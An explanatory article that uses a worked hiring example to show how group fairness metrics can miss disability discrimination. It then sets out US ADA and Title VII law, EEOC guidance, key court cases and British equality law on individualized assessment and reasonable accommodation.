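# Why group fairness metrics fail for disability, and what individualized standards mean for AI decision systems

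## Group fairness metrics and disability law

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions about people are just, and how to check. Most of its practical tools are group fairness metrics, which compare a system's average results for one group with those for another. An auditor who suspects a hiring program of discriminating against women will typically compare the share of women who get through with the share of men. Under disability discrimination law, the question is whether a particular person could do the job, or is entitled to the service, with a reasonable change to the way things are done.

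The two traditions developed largely separately, one in computer science and the other in statutes and court cases, and their members use the word "fairness" for different things. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a practical problem. Its main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. People argued bitterly over whether COMPAS was fair, partly because they had never made clear how they were assessing fairness.

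### How a hiring system reaches a decision

An automated decision system turns recorded facts about a person into a score, compares the score with a threshold and issues a decision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal employment discrimination law, lists common kinds in *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring software: scanners that rank résumés by keyword, chatbots that reject candidates who lack a preset requirement, video software that rates facial expressions and speech patterns, and games or tests that produce a "job fit" score.

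The score is often a prediction. A developer takes records of past employees, marks some as successes (for good reviews, say, or two years without quitting), and fits a model that estimates how likely a new applicant is to become one. The employer then picks a threshold, which may depend as much on how many people it has time to interview as on any idea of competence. The US Department of Justice warns in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* that employers have historically kept disabled people out of many jobs, so a tool that compares applicants with current successful employees may be comparing them with a workforce that contains few disabled people.

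A hypothetical insurer is hiring claims clerks and has 160 applicants from two groups, A and B. A program gives each applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, meant to be the probability that the applicant would do the job well. Everyone who scores at least 0.5 gets an interview. Suppose also that an all-knowing observer knows who would actually do the job well.

| Group | Score | Decision | Applicants | Would do the job well |
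|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Interview | 50 | 40 |
| A | 0.2 | Reject | 50 | 10 |
| B | 0.8 | Interview | 20 | 16 |
| B | 0.2 | Reject | 40 | 8 |

### Five measures of the same table

G is an applicant's group and S is the applicant's score. Ŷ = 1 means the applicant gets an interview, and Y = 1 means the applicant would do the job well. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that gets an interview.

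That share is the group's selection rate. It is 50/100, or 50%, for group A and 20/60, or 33%, for group B. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = 0.33 / 0.50 = 0.67

Demographic parity is the requirement that the selection rates be equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Here they differ by 17 percentage points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) follows a common research convention and treats a gap below 10 points as broadly acceptable. The insurer's program would fail by that standard.

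Equalized odds brings in the truth about the applicants. It requires equal selection rates among those who would do the job well and, separately, among those who would not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, this compares true-positive rates. Of the 50 people in group A who would do well, 40 get an interview (80%), compared with 16 of 24 in group B (67%). With y = 0, it compares false-positive rates. Of the 50 people in group A who would not do well, 10 get an interview (20%), compared with 4 of 36 in group B (11%). The program fails both comparisons because applicants from group A are more likely to get an interview whether or not they would do well.

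Calibration runs the other way, from the score to the truth. Among people who receive a score of p, a share p should turn out to do the job well, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = p, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = p, G = B) = p

The program is perfect on this measure. Among people with a score of 0.8, 40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B would do well, which is 80% in each group. Among people with a score of 0.2, 10 out of 50 in group A and 8 out of 40 in group B would do well, which is 20% in each group.

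These metrics generally conflict when groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the predicted outcome (50% in group A, 40% in group B). Chouldechova proved in 2017 that several of them cannot all hold in that case except under narrow conditions. The insurer's program, for example, is exactly calibrated but fails both demographic parity and equalized odds.

Choosing a metric is therefore a value judgment. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metrics by whose standpoint they reflect. Demographic parity and equalized odds reflect the standpoint of the person being evaluated, who wants the same chance as anyone else. Calibration and related criteria reflect the standpoint of the decision maker, who wants a score to mean the same thing for everybody.

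The metrics also require different data. An auditor can compare selection rates using only the decisions and a group label for each applicant. Equalized odds and calibration also require the outcomes in the last column of the table. An employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed, and its performance records for those it hired may reflect past prejudice. Grazioso and colleagues point out that a system that reproduced such records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds.

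### The four-fifths rule and Title VII

The impact ratio comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice jointly adopted so that the U.S. government would judge employment tests by a single set of principles. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In a 2023 EEOC illustration, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 threshold. The insurer's program, with a ratio of 0.67, also falls below the threshold.

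The agencies qualified the rule from the start. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers. The EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" that can be used to draw a first inference and prompt a search for more information.

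More importantly, the agencies that wrote the four-fifths rule did not offer it as a test for disability discrimination. The Guidelines require employers to keep records by sex and by a list of racial and ethnic groups, and their scope section expressly excludes the duty not to discriminate on the basis of disability under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, then the main federal disability statute.

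*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists later turned the four-fifths rule, a regulator's screening device, into a "disparate impact" metric and built it into popular fairness software. The Guidelines compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, while the metric compares a minority with the majority, even when the majority does not have the highest rate. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Narla applies the 0.8 threshold to data on criminal justice, health care and education, but calls it a research convention in those settings.

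Watkins and colleagues also note that the metric's result changes if one counts rejections instead of selections. Suppose a screen passes 98% of one group and 92% of another. The impact ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold, but members of the second group are four times as likely to be rejected.

Disparate impact is a legal doctrine covering discrimination through a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. The ratio is at most one piece of evidence in a disparate impact case. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the US law against employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A power company had required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs, which kept out Black workers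 at a much higher rate than white workers. The Court held that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". If a practice excludes Black workers and the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance, it is unlawful, whatever the employer intended.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and although the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has now called the Guidelines' reading of Title VII unconstitutional, the statute still sets out who must prove what:

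1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on one of the protected grounds.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the person complaining can win by pointing to an alternative practice that would serve the employer comparably well with less impact, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

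In the insurer's case, a rejected applicant from group B would first present the selection rates in court. The applicant would normally have to identify the part of the process that caused the disparity, but the statute allows a challenge to the whole process if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, which could matter for an opaque scoring model. A bad ratio opens a Title VII case but does not decide it, because the remaining steps concern the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says the test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows considers that question as apt for a machine that scores résumés as for the paper tests of the 1960s.

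Title VII also restricts what an employer may do about a bad ratio. A standard technical fix for unequal results, which Narla tested, is to give each group its own threshold. The statute forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The insurer may look for a better test, but it must score everyone the same way on it.

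### The Americans with Disabilities Act

Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) in 1990. Its employment provisions, in Title I, cover employers with 15 or more employees and protect "qualified individuals" with disabilities. Nearly all of these terms have legal definitions.

A disability is a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as seeing, walking or concentrating. The act also protects people who have a record of such an impairment, and people an employer rejects because it believes they have an impairment. The Department of Justice gives examples as varied as diabetes, cerebral palsy, deafness, blindness, epilepsy, autism, intellectual disabilities and mental health conditions. It adds that a disability affects each person differently.

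A qualified individual is someone who can perform the essential functions of the job with or without reasonable accommodation. Essential functions are the fundamental duties. For a claims clerk, they would probably include assessing claims and writing to customers, but probably not carrying a box up from the storeroom twice a year. Under the U.S. Code (2022), a job description that the employer wrote before advertising or interviewing counts as evidence of the essential functions. The phrase "with or without" means that being qualified can depend on what a person would be able to do after a change that nobody has made yet.

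Such a change is a reasonable accommodation, an adjustment to how things are done that lets a disabled person compete, work or take part. British law calls this a reasonable adjustment. The statutory list includes accessible facilities, modified work schedules, reassignment to a vacant position, new or altered equipment, and readers or interpreters. It also includes "appropriate adjustment or modifications of examinations", so the duty covers the hiring test as well as the job.

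An employer does not have to provide an accommodation that would cause undue hardship, which the act defines as "significant difficulty or expense". The factors include the nature and cost of the accommodation and the financial resources of the facility that would provide it. The same request can therefore create a duty for one employer and not for another. Rebuilding an online test to work with screen-reading software may be a minor expense for a national insurer and unaffordable for a firm of twenty people.

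Treating everyone identically can itself be discrimination under the ADA. An employer discriminates if it fails to make a reasonable accommodation for the known limitations of an otherwise qualified applicant, unless it can demonstrate undue hardship. It also discriminates if it refuses someone a job because they would need an accommodation, or if it uses tests that screen out a disabled individual without justification. An employer charged with failing to accommodate cannot defend itself by showing that it gave every applicant the same test under the same conditions, because that may be exactly what the applicant is complaining about. It may well have to give a blind applicant a different test, for example. This is close to the reverse of the Title VII rule on test scores, which bars an employer from using different cutoffs for women and men.

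The Department of Justice gives the example of an applicant with a vision impairment who applies to be a staff assistant in a school district. The district uses a computer-based test that requires sight. The applicant could do the job but does poorly on the test and is not hired. The test may have measured office skills fairly for most candidates, but this applicant's score reflected eyesight instead. The department says the employer must use an accessible test that measures job skills or adjust the hiring process in some other way. Because this duty concerns known limitations, applicants will usually have to request an adjustment, and they can only do so if they know how they will be assessed. The department therefore suggests that employers tell applicants what technology will be used and how it will evaluate them, and ensure that requesting an adjustment does not count against anyone.

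The department is wary of checking such tools only by group. In another of its examples, a state transportation agency designs its hiring technology to avoid discriminating against blind applicants, but the agency may still violate the ADA if the technology discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy.

The insurer's table can include such a case without revealing it. Suppose that one of the ten capable people in group A whom the program rejected is blind, and that she scored 0.2 because the insurer's timed online game does not work with her screen reader. She asked for an accessible version, which would have cost little, but the insurer refused. With it she would have scored 0.8. Giving her the interview would raise group A's selection rate from 50% to 51% and its true-positive rate from 80% to 82%. Improving the program until group B's figures matched group A's on every metric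 would not help her, since her score would still be 0.2. Can a system pass every group comparison and still discriminate unlawfully against a disabled person?

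## How the ADA tests a screening tool

The ADA lets a single person whom a test screens out bring a claim, regardless of how the test affects everyone else. Congress listed seven forms of employment discrimination in the U.S. Code's *§ 12112. Discrimination*, and three apply directly to scored tests. These three overlap, so a rejected applicant can rely on more than one.

### The statutory test

Paragraph (b)(5) requires employers to accommodate only the "known" limitations of an "otherwise qualified individual with a disability". The blind applicant has a simple claim under it because the insurer refused her request for an accessible game. Under *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002), a Supreme Court decision on accommodation at work, she would need to show only that her request seems reasonable on its face. The insurer would then have to prove undue hardship, which is difficult when the fix costs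 little.

Paragraph (b)(6) would apply even if she had never asked, because it does not require the employer to have known about the disability. It covers any job requirement, test or other criterion that screens out, or is apt to screen out, either "an individual with a disability or a class" of disabled people. A person is screened out when they lose an opportunity because a disability lowered their result on a selection criterion. While someone bringing a disparate impact case under Title VII must show that a practice harms one group more than another, an applicant suing under (b)(6) can instead show that it harmed her. A federal appeals court read the paragraph this way in *Gonzales v. City of New Braunfels* (1999).

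The employer can defend its test by proving that the test is job-related for the position and "consistent with business necessity". Title VII uses similar words, but the ADA's section on defenses also requires the employer to show that "such performance cannot be accomplished by reasonable accommodation". The employer therefore has to rule out a less harmful alternative, whereas under Title VII the person complaining has to find one once the employer has justified its test.

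The employer must also justify the test "as used by" that employer. Even good evidence from a vendor that a game measures memory does not show that the insurer needs claims clerks who score at least 0.5 on it.

Paragraph (b)(7) requires an employer to choose and give tests in "the most effective manner" to ensure that the results reflect the skill or aptitude the test "purports to measure", rather than an applicant's "impaired sensory, manual, or speaking skills". Tests of those skills are excepted, so an employer hiring a piano tuner may test hearing. But an employer may not let poor hearing lower the score on an arithmetic test. The paragraph is narrower than (b)(6) because it mentions only sensory, manual and speaking skills. An applicant whose depression lowers a personality test score would probably have to rely on the other two paragraphs.

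The burdens of proof in a screen-out case fall as follows:

| Question | Who must prove it | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Does she have a disability? | Applicant | She is blind |
| Can she perform the essential functions, with or without accommodation? | Applicant | Past work, references, or a sample of claims work |
| Did the test screen her out because of the disability? | Applicant | She scored 0.2 because the game did not work with her screen reader |
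| Is the test, as used, job-related and consistent with business necessity? | Insurer | Evidence linking game scores to the work of a claims clerk |
| Would accommodation fail to solve the problem? | Insurer | Hard to show, since an accessible version would have cost little |

None of these questions requires counting the other blind applicants or calculating a selection rate. The second is likely to be the hardest for the applicant, because a court doesn't know what the all-knowing observer of the insurer's table knows, that she would do the job well, and she never got the chance to show it.

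### The EEOC's guidance on AI

In May 2022 employers got an official explanation of how these rules apply to software, the EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022). It had no legal force of its own, and the agency presented it as an application of existing principles. The EEOC identified three common ways for an employer to violate the ADA with an algorithm:

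- The employer does not provide an accommodation that an applicant or employee needs for the algorithm to rate them "fairly and accurately".
- The employer relies on a tool that screens out someone who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation, whether or not anyone intended that result.
- The tool asks about disability, or amounts to a medical examination, before the employer has made a conditional job offer.

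According to the agency, applicants can request an accommodation without mentioning the ADA. They only have to tell the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult or lower their result. The employer may ask for medical documents if the need is not obvious. If the documents show that a disability might make the assessment less accurate, the employer must offer another format or a more accurate assessment, unless doing so would cause undue hardship.

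The agency's example is an applicant with limited manual dexterity who must use a keyboard or trackpad to take a timed knowledge test. The employer would have to provide an accommodation, such as letting the applicant answer aloud. If no change would make the test accessible, the employer must consider a different test of the same knowledge. But it never has to lower its production standards or drop an essential function of the job.

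Buying a test from a vendor does little to protect an employer from liability. According to the EEOC, if an applicant tells the vendor that a medical condition is interfering with the test and the vendor does nothing, the employer would probably be responsible even if it never heard about the problem.

Screen-out can happen even when a program works as its designers intended. The agency described a chatbot that rejects everyone with a significant gap in their employment history. If an applicant stopped working to have medical treatment, the bot may have screened that person out because of a disability. In another example, video software infers problem-solving ability from speech patterns and gives a low rating to an applicant with a speech impediment. Both applicants lose an opportunity because of a disability, even though the chatbot recorded the employment gap accurately and the video software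 probably measured speech rather than problem-solving ability.

A lawful question can also cause unlawful screen-out. The EEOC did not consider it a disability inquiry for a personality test to ask whether an applicant's friends would call them generally optimistic. But an applicant with major depressive disorder who answers no and loses the job as a result may have a screen-out claim.

The guidance is most useful on two claims that vendors make, one of which is that a tool is "bias-free". The EEOC explained that this typically means the vendor has tried to prevent disparate impact under Title VII, often by comparing the average results of demographic groups and modifying the tool to reduce the differences. A tool modified in the same way for disability could still screen out a disabled person. "Each disability is unique", the agency wrote, and one person may do badly because of a disability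 "regardless of how well other individuals with disabilities fare on the assessment".

The other claim is that a tool is "validated", meaning that evidence meeting professional standards shows it accurately measures or predicts a trait that matters for the job. That evidence normally covers most people under typical conditions. It may not apply to a blind applicant who cannot see a memory game, or to an applicant with PTSD who would work in a quieter room than other employees.

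Vendors often validate their tests against the Uniform Guidelines, but the EEOC has pointed out that, under the appendix to its ADA regulations, the Guidelines do not apply to disability discrimination. An employer with an impact ratio of 1 and an extensive validation report may have a strong answer to a Title VII claim, but neither settles an ADA claim. The validation study could still help show that the test is job-related.

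The agency is now trying to withdraw its interpretation of the Guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency plans to issue a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Because the Guidelines never governed disability claims, the withdrawal would not change the ADA test.

The EEOC removed its guidance on AI and disability from its website on January 27, 2025, as Cullen (2025) reported the next day in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*. President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to review AI policies made under President Biden. In March 2026, the EEOC's page about AI and the ADA still existed, but its link to the guidance was dead (National Law Review, *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance*, 2026).

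The statute did not change. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), an alert to employers from the law firm Cooley, advised that the ADA still applies to AI tools. Employers' lawyers told Cullen much the same. One of them, Joseph Lockinger, thought that agencies might open fewer investigations on their own but that rejected applicants could still sue. The main loss is probably the practical one that applicants and small employers no longer have an official plain-English explanation of what a screen-out is.

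The Department of Justice published shorter companion guidance for state and local government employers. It enforces the ADA for those employers, while the EEOC covers private and federal ones. The guidance was still online in July 2026 and still referred readers to the EEOC document. The department agrees with the EEOC on the law, writing that employers violate the ADA if their technology unfairly screens out a qualified person. One of its examples is a county that uses facial and voice analysis to evaluate applicants, and so may screen out qualified people with autism or speech impairments.

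The department was firmer than the EEOC. It wrote that employers "must evaluate" whether a technology unlawfully screens people out, while the EEOC mostly offered "promising practices". The department's guidance was shorter and did not discuss "bias-free" or validated tools. Both agencies said their guidance was not binding. A court deciding a case about an algorithm would therefore start with the statute and earlier decisions, many of which do not involve computers.

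### How courts came to judge one person at a time

The leading case is about Gene Arline, who had taught elementary school in Nassau County, Florida, since 1966. A hospital had treated her for tuberculosis in 1957, and the disease stayed in remission for twenty years, but cultures were positive once in 1977 and twice in 1978. The school board dismissed her in 1979, "not because she had done anything wrong" but because the illness kept coming back. She sued under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bars disability discrimination in programs that receive federal money. The trial judge found that a contagious disease was not a handicap under the law and that, even if it was, she was not qualified to teach.

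In *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), the Supreme Court disagreed on the first point and sent the second back for further findings because the trial judge had not established whether Arline was contagious when the board dismissed her. The Court held that a judge deciding whether someone in her position is qualified will usually need to conduct an "individualized inquiry" based on reasonable medical judgments about how the disease spreads, how long the person remains infectious, how badly others might be hurt, and how probable transmission and harm are. The judge then asks whether a reasonable accommodation would solve the problem.

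The Court's reasoning applies well beyond tuberculosis. The Court conceded that some people with contagious diseases endanger others, but held that this does not justify excluding all of them from the law's protection, because then nobody would look at the medical evidence in a particular case. Statistics were still relevant, since the probability of transmission is partly statistical, but figures about tuberculosis patients in general could not replace evidence about Arline. The trial judge later found that she had been qualified.

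Fourteen years later, the Court applied similar reasoning to the ADA in *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Martin* (2001). Casey Martin was a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder that had withered his right leg. Walking a full course risked hemorrhage and a fracture bad enough to require amputation. He asked to use a golf cart in the last stage of qualifying, where players had to walk, and sent detailed medical records to support his request. The PGA Tour refused to review them. It argued that comparing competitors is meaningful only if they all play under identical rules, which is also the usual argument for standardized tests.

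Martin's case fell under the part of the ADA that covers places open to the public, so the Tour had to modify its rules unless this would "fundamentally alter" the event. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, considered the purpose of the walking rule, which the Tour said was to test shot-making under fatigue. The trial judge had found that walking the course, about five miles over five hours, used around 500 calories and did not cause significant fatigue under normal circumstances. Even with a cart, Martin had to walk more than a mile, and his condition tired him more than walking tired the other players. Letting him ride therefore did not defeat the rule's purpose. The ADA required the Tour to inquire into "a particular person's disability", which it had refused to do.

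The majority also limited its ruling by distinguishing Martin from players for whom walking is uncomfortable but possible. For them, a cart might be a reasonable change without being a necessary one. Stevens acknowledged that judging requests one by one would impose some burden, but he expected only a "handful" of requests from athletes that talented. An employer screening thousands of applicants could face many more. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the rules of a game are arbitrary, so no court can sensibly call one of them inessential. He imagined parents asking for an extra strike for a Little League batter with attention deficit disorder. His objection is weaker in hiring, where a test is supposed to serve a purpose outside itself and the employer can say what that purpose is.

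The Ninth Circuit's *Bates v. United Parcel Service* (2007) is the case closest to automated screening, because it concerned a simple pass mark. Federal rules set a hearing standard for drivers of commercial vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more. UPS applied the same standard to its lighter delivery vans, rated at 9,318 pounds or less, according to *Bates v. United Parcel Serv* (2008), a case note by the law firm Proskauer. Deaf employees and applicants sued, and the trial court barred the blanket standard and ordered UPS to assess candidates individually.

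The appeals court did not approve the standard, but it reversed, mainly because the trial court had not properly analyzed whether the plaintiffs were qualified. The plaintiffs had to show that they could perform the essential functions of the job, which included driving safely. UPS had to prove, as part of its defense, the connection it claimed between hearing and safe driving.

The court also dropped a test from one of its earlier cases that it had based partly on a Title VII defense. That defense lets an employer exclude a whole class if nearly all of its members could not do the job safely, or if there is no practical way to tell which of them could. Under *Bates*, the employer must instead show, in the ADA's own terms, that its standard fairly and accurately measures a person's ability to do the work. An employer using an automated screen therefore cannot simply borrow a cutoff from another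 setting, though an applicant must do more than show that the cutoff is crude to win.

### Where individual inquiry stops

The individual inquiry can also work against the person who asks for it. Hallie Kirkingburg, who could see properly with only one eye, drove trucks for the grocery chain Albertson's after a doctor wrongly certified that he met the federal vision standard. The company fired him when a later examination revealed the mistake, and refused to take him back after he obtained a waiver under an experimental federal program.

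In *Albertson's, Inc. v. Kirkingburg* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled for the employer. It held that people with monocular vision must each prove, with more than a diagnosis, that their own sight is substantially limited. It also held that an employer may enforce a federal safety standard that applies to the job, and need not justify that standard even if the government sometimes waives it. UPS could not use this defense for its lighter vans because the federal hearing standard did not cover them.

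Congress has since made it easier to prove a disability. The Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA)* recounts that Congress amended the ADA in 2008, after a series of restrictive court decisions, to restore what it called "a broad scope of protection". The holding on federal safety standards still stands. A program that checks whether applicants for a heavy-truck job meet the federal vision standard is therefore much easier to defend legally than one that applies the standard to drivers the standard does not cover.

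As a separate defense, the ADA allows an employer to require that an individual not pose a "direct threat" to others in the workplace, meaning a significant risk that reasonable accommodation cannot eliminate. EEOC regulations require the employer to assess the person's present ability to do the job safely, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. The employer must consider how long the risk will last, how severe and how likely the harm is, and how soon it might occur. Apart from the last, these factors are close to the list in *Arline*.

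The EEOC had extended the defense to people who endanger only themselves, although the statute mentions only other people. Mario Echazabal, who had worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery since 1972, challenged the extension after losing his work there. When he applied to work for Chevron itself, its medical examinations found a liver condition, later identified as hepatitis C, which its doctors thought the refinery's chemicals would aggravate. Chevron withdrew its offer and asked the contractor employing him to move him away from the chemicals or off the site.

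A unanimous Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002). Echazabal's side had argued that Congress meant to stop employers from deciding, for disabled people's own good, which risks they may take. The Court said that an employer relying on the regulation must make an individualized medical judgment rather than act on a stereotype. The appeals court then held that a jury could find Chevron's judgment inadequate because specialists disagreed with the company's doctors. The decision lets employers consider a worker's own safety, but it does not support a score that rejects everyone whose records suggest liver disease.

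Some employers may not need to assess individuals. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Exxon permanently barred employees who had ever been treated for substance abuse from certain safety-sensitive jobs. In *EEOC v. Exxon Corp.* (2000), a federal appeals court held that an employer can defend an across-the-board safety rule as a business necessity, without proving that each person is a direct threat. The employer must still justify the rule, and the size and probability of the harm both count. This is probably the best precedent for an employer that wants to apply one automated cutoff to everyone, but it helps most with jobs where mistakes could kill people and very little with jobs such as claims clerk.

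### Adjustments in British law

British law reaches many of the same results in a different way. Under the Equality Act 2010, employers and service providers must make reasonable adjustments when a rule, a physical feature or the lack of an aid puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. The duty arises at different times for employers and service providers.

In employment, the duty to make adjustments is owed to a particular person. It usually arises when someone asks for an adjustment, but it also applies without a formal request if the employer knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the person is disabled and likely to be at a disadvantage. In services, the duty is anticipatory, so a provider has to think about disabled people in general before any of them seeks its services.

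If the insurer operated in London, the two duties would apply to different parts of its business. It would have to plan for blind customers when it designed its online claims form, but for its hiring game it could in principle wait until it knew, or ought to have known, that a blind person was applying. An employer that buys one game for thousands of applicants still has good reason to act earlier, because changing the game at the last minute may be slow and expensive.

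The Equality Act also prohibits "discrimination arising from disability". This is unfavorable treatment because of something that results from a person's disability, unless the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The person does not need to show that someone without the disability was treated better in the same circumstances.

Parliament wrote the provision after the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had made an earlier law almost useless in *Lewisham v Malcolm* (2008). A council tried to evict a tenant with schizophrenia who had sublet his flat. The judges compared him with a tenant without schizophrenia who had also sublet, and found that the council would have evicted both. The 2010 act does not require this comparison.

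For automated hiring, the British test is in some ways a better fit than the American one. In the EEOC's example, a chatbot rejects an applicant because of an employment gap that resulted from medical treatment. In Britain, the gap is the "something" that arose from the disability, and the employer must justify rejecting her for it. She does not have to prove separately that she is qualified, although her ability to do the job would matter to the justification. But the employer is not liable if it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. A chatbot that records only dates of employment may leave the employer with that defense.

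Susan Archibald, the claimant in the UK's best-known case on adjustments, was a road sweeper for Fife Council in Scotland until a complication of minor surgery left her almost unable to walk. She retrained for office work and applied for more than a hundred jobs with the council, all at a slightly higher grade. The council's policy required her to compete for each one at interview. She got none of them, and the council dismissed her.

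In *Archibald v Fife Council* (2004), decided under the Disability Discrimination Act 1995, the House of Lords held that a reasonable adjustment could include moving a disabled employee into a suitable vacancy without a competitive interview. It sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether the council should have done so. Baroness Hale said the duty "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment". In such a case, even a perfectly accessible and accurate selection test might not be enough, because the employer might have to let the employee skip the competition. American appeals courts disagree about whether the ADA requires an employer to give a qualified disabled employee a vacant job or only a chance to compete for it.

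The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) puts the individual duty into international law. It counts denying reasonable accommodation as discrimination, and defines such accommodation as necessary and appropriate changes "where needed in a particular case" that do not impose a disproportionate or undue burden. The UK and the EU are parties to the convention. The United States signed it in 2009, but the Senate has not ratified it. The UN committee that monitors the convention distinguishes this duty from accessibility, which governments and service providers owe to groups and must plan for in advance. In the committee's view, a person with a rare impairment may need an accommodation that no accessibility standard covers. A hiring test that meets every published standard could therefore still need changes for a particular applicant.

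## Why averages hide exclusion and subgroups are too small to test

The blind applicant in the insurer's table was one of 160 people, so she made little difference to the group figures. But a group comparison can also miss the exclusion of every blind applicant in a much larger pool. Suppose 10,000 people play the insurer's timed game in a national recruitment drive. The all-knowing observer also knows who has which disability. The selection rate here is the share who pass the game.

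| Applicants | Number | Pass | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 9,200 | 1,840 | 20% |
| Blind | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Hand tremor | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Other disabilities | 720 | 158 | 21.9% |
| All disabled applicants | 800 | 160 | 20% |

An auditor who compares disabled with non-disabled applicants finds a 20% pass rate in both groups, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0 and exact demographic parity. Yet every blind applicant has failed, and so have 38 of the 40 applicants with a hand tremor.

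The disabled group's selection rate is an average of the rates inside it, weighted by size:

(40 × 0% + 40 × 5% + 720 × 21.9%) / 800 = 20%

Blind applicants make up 5% of the disabled group, so failing all of them instead of passing a fifth lowers the group's rate by only one percentage point. The 720 applicants with other disabilities made up for this by passing slightly more often than average, which could easily be luck. Even if they had passed at only 20%, the disabled group's rate would have been 18.25% and the impact ratio 0.91, still well above four-fifths. If everyone else passed at the normal rate, the game could shut out 160 of the 800 disabled applicants before the ratio fell below 0.8.

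### Diversity and outliers

When Trewin (2018) described this problem in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, researchers had already found gender, race and age bias in machine learning but had hardly looked at disability. Trewin argued that disability is not a variable with a few possible values, because impairments differ in kind and severity, they change over time, and one person can have several. Even people with the same diagnosis, such as autism, may have little in common.

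Small subgroups cause problems before any audit takes place. Machine learning finds patterns that many examples share, and developers often treat unusual examples as noise and discard them. Even if developers keep them, the data may include too few people with a given type and degree of disability for a model to generalize about them. A more complex model might fit the data on those few people closely but learn details that don't hold for others with the same disability. Developers tend to prefer simpler models, which may make poor or unfairly negative predictions about anyone unusual.

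The standard remedy is to collect a more balanced set of examples. IBM did this for its face-analysis software after researchers found that leading systems made many more errors on Black women than on white men, and it reduced the disparity about tenfold. Trewin thought this would be much harder for disability because there are so many forms and degrees to balance. She advised gathering data from the affected groups where possible, but expected that "there will always be outlier individuals".

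In Trewin's hiring example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them disabled, and software picks 20 for interview. Demographic parity requires one disabled interviewee. Five of the disabled applicants use screen readers or magnifiers, which slow them down on an online test that is not fully accessible. If the software scores slow answers as low skill, it may reject all five, and interviewing any one of the other 45 would still satisfy parity. Trewin concluded that testing disabled people as a single group can conceal discrimination against subgroups, but that auditors will rarely have enough data, or enough detail about people's disabilities, to test each subgroup.

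Fixing one subgroup at a time can leave another excluded. The Department of Justice gives the example of technology that is fair to blind applicants but perhaps not to autistic ones. Suppose the insurer adds a sound-based version of the game, and 8 of the 40 blind applicants now pass. The disabled group's selection rate rises to 21%, above the non-disabled rate, while applicants with a tremor still pass at 5%. An audit that had added "blind" as a category would show complete success. The department advises employers to examine hiring technologies before use and regularly afterward.

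Binns and Kirkham (2021) reached a similar conclusion from British law in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*. They argue that AI fairness for disabled people needs its own principles because equality law treats disability differently from other characteristics, most obviously by imposing a duty to make reasonable adjustments.

Racial groups are diverse too, so averages over them can also mislead. When Trewin wrote, computer scientists already had a technical answer, which was to test a large number of subgroups at once.

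### Testing many subgroups

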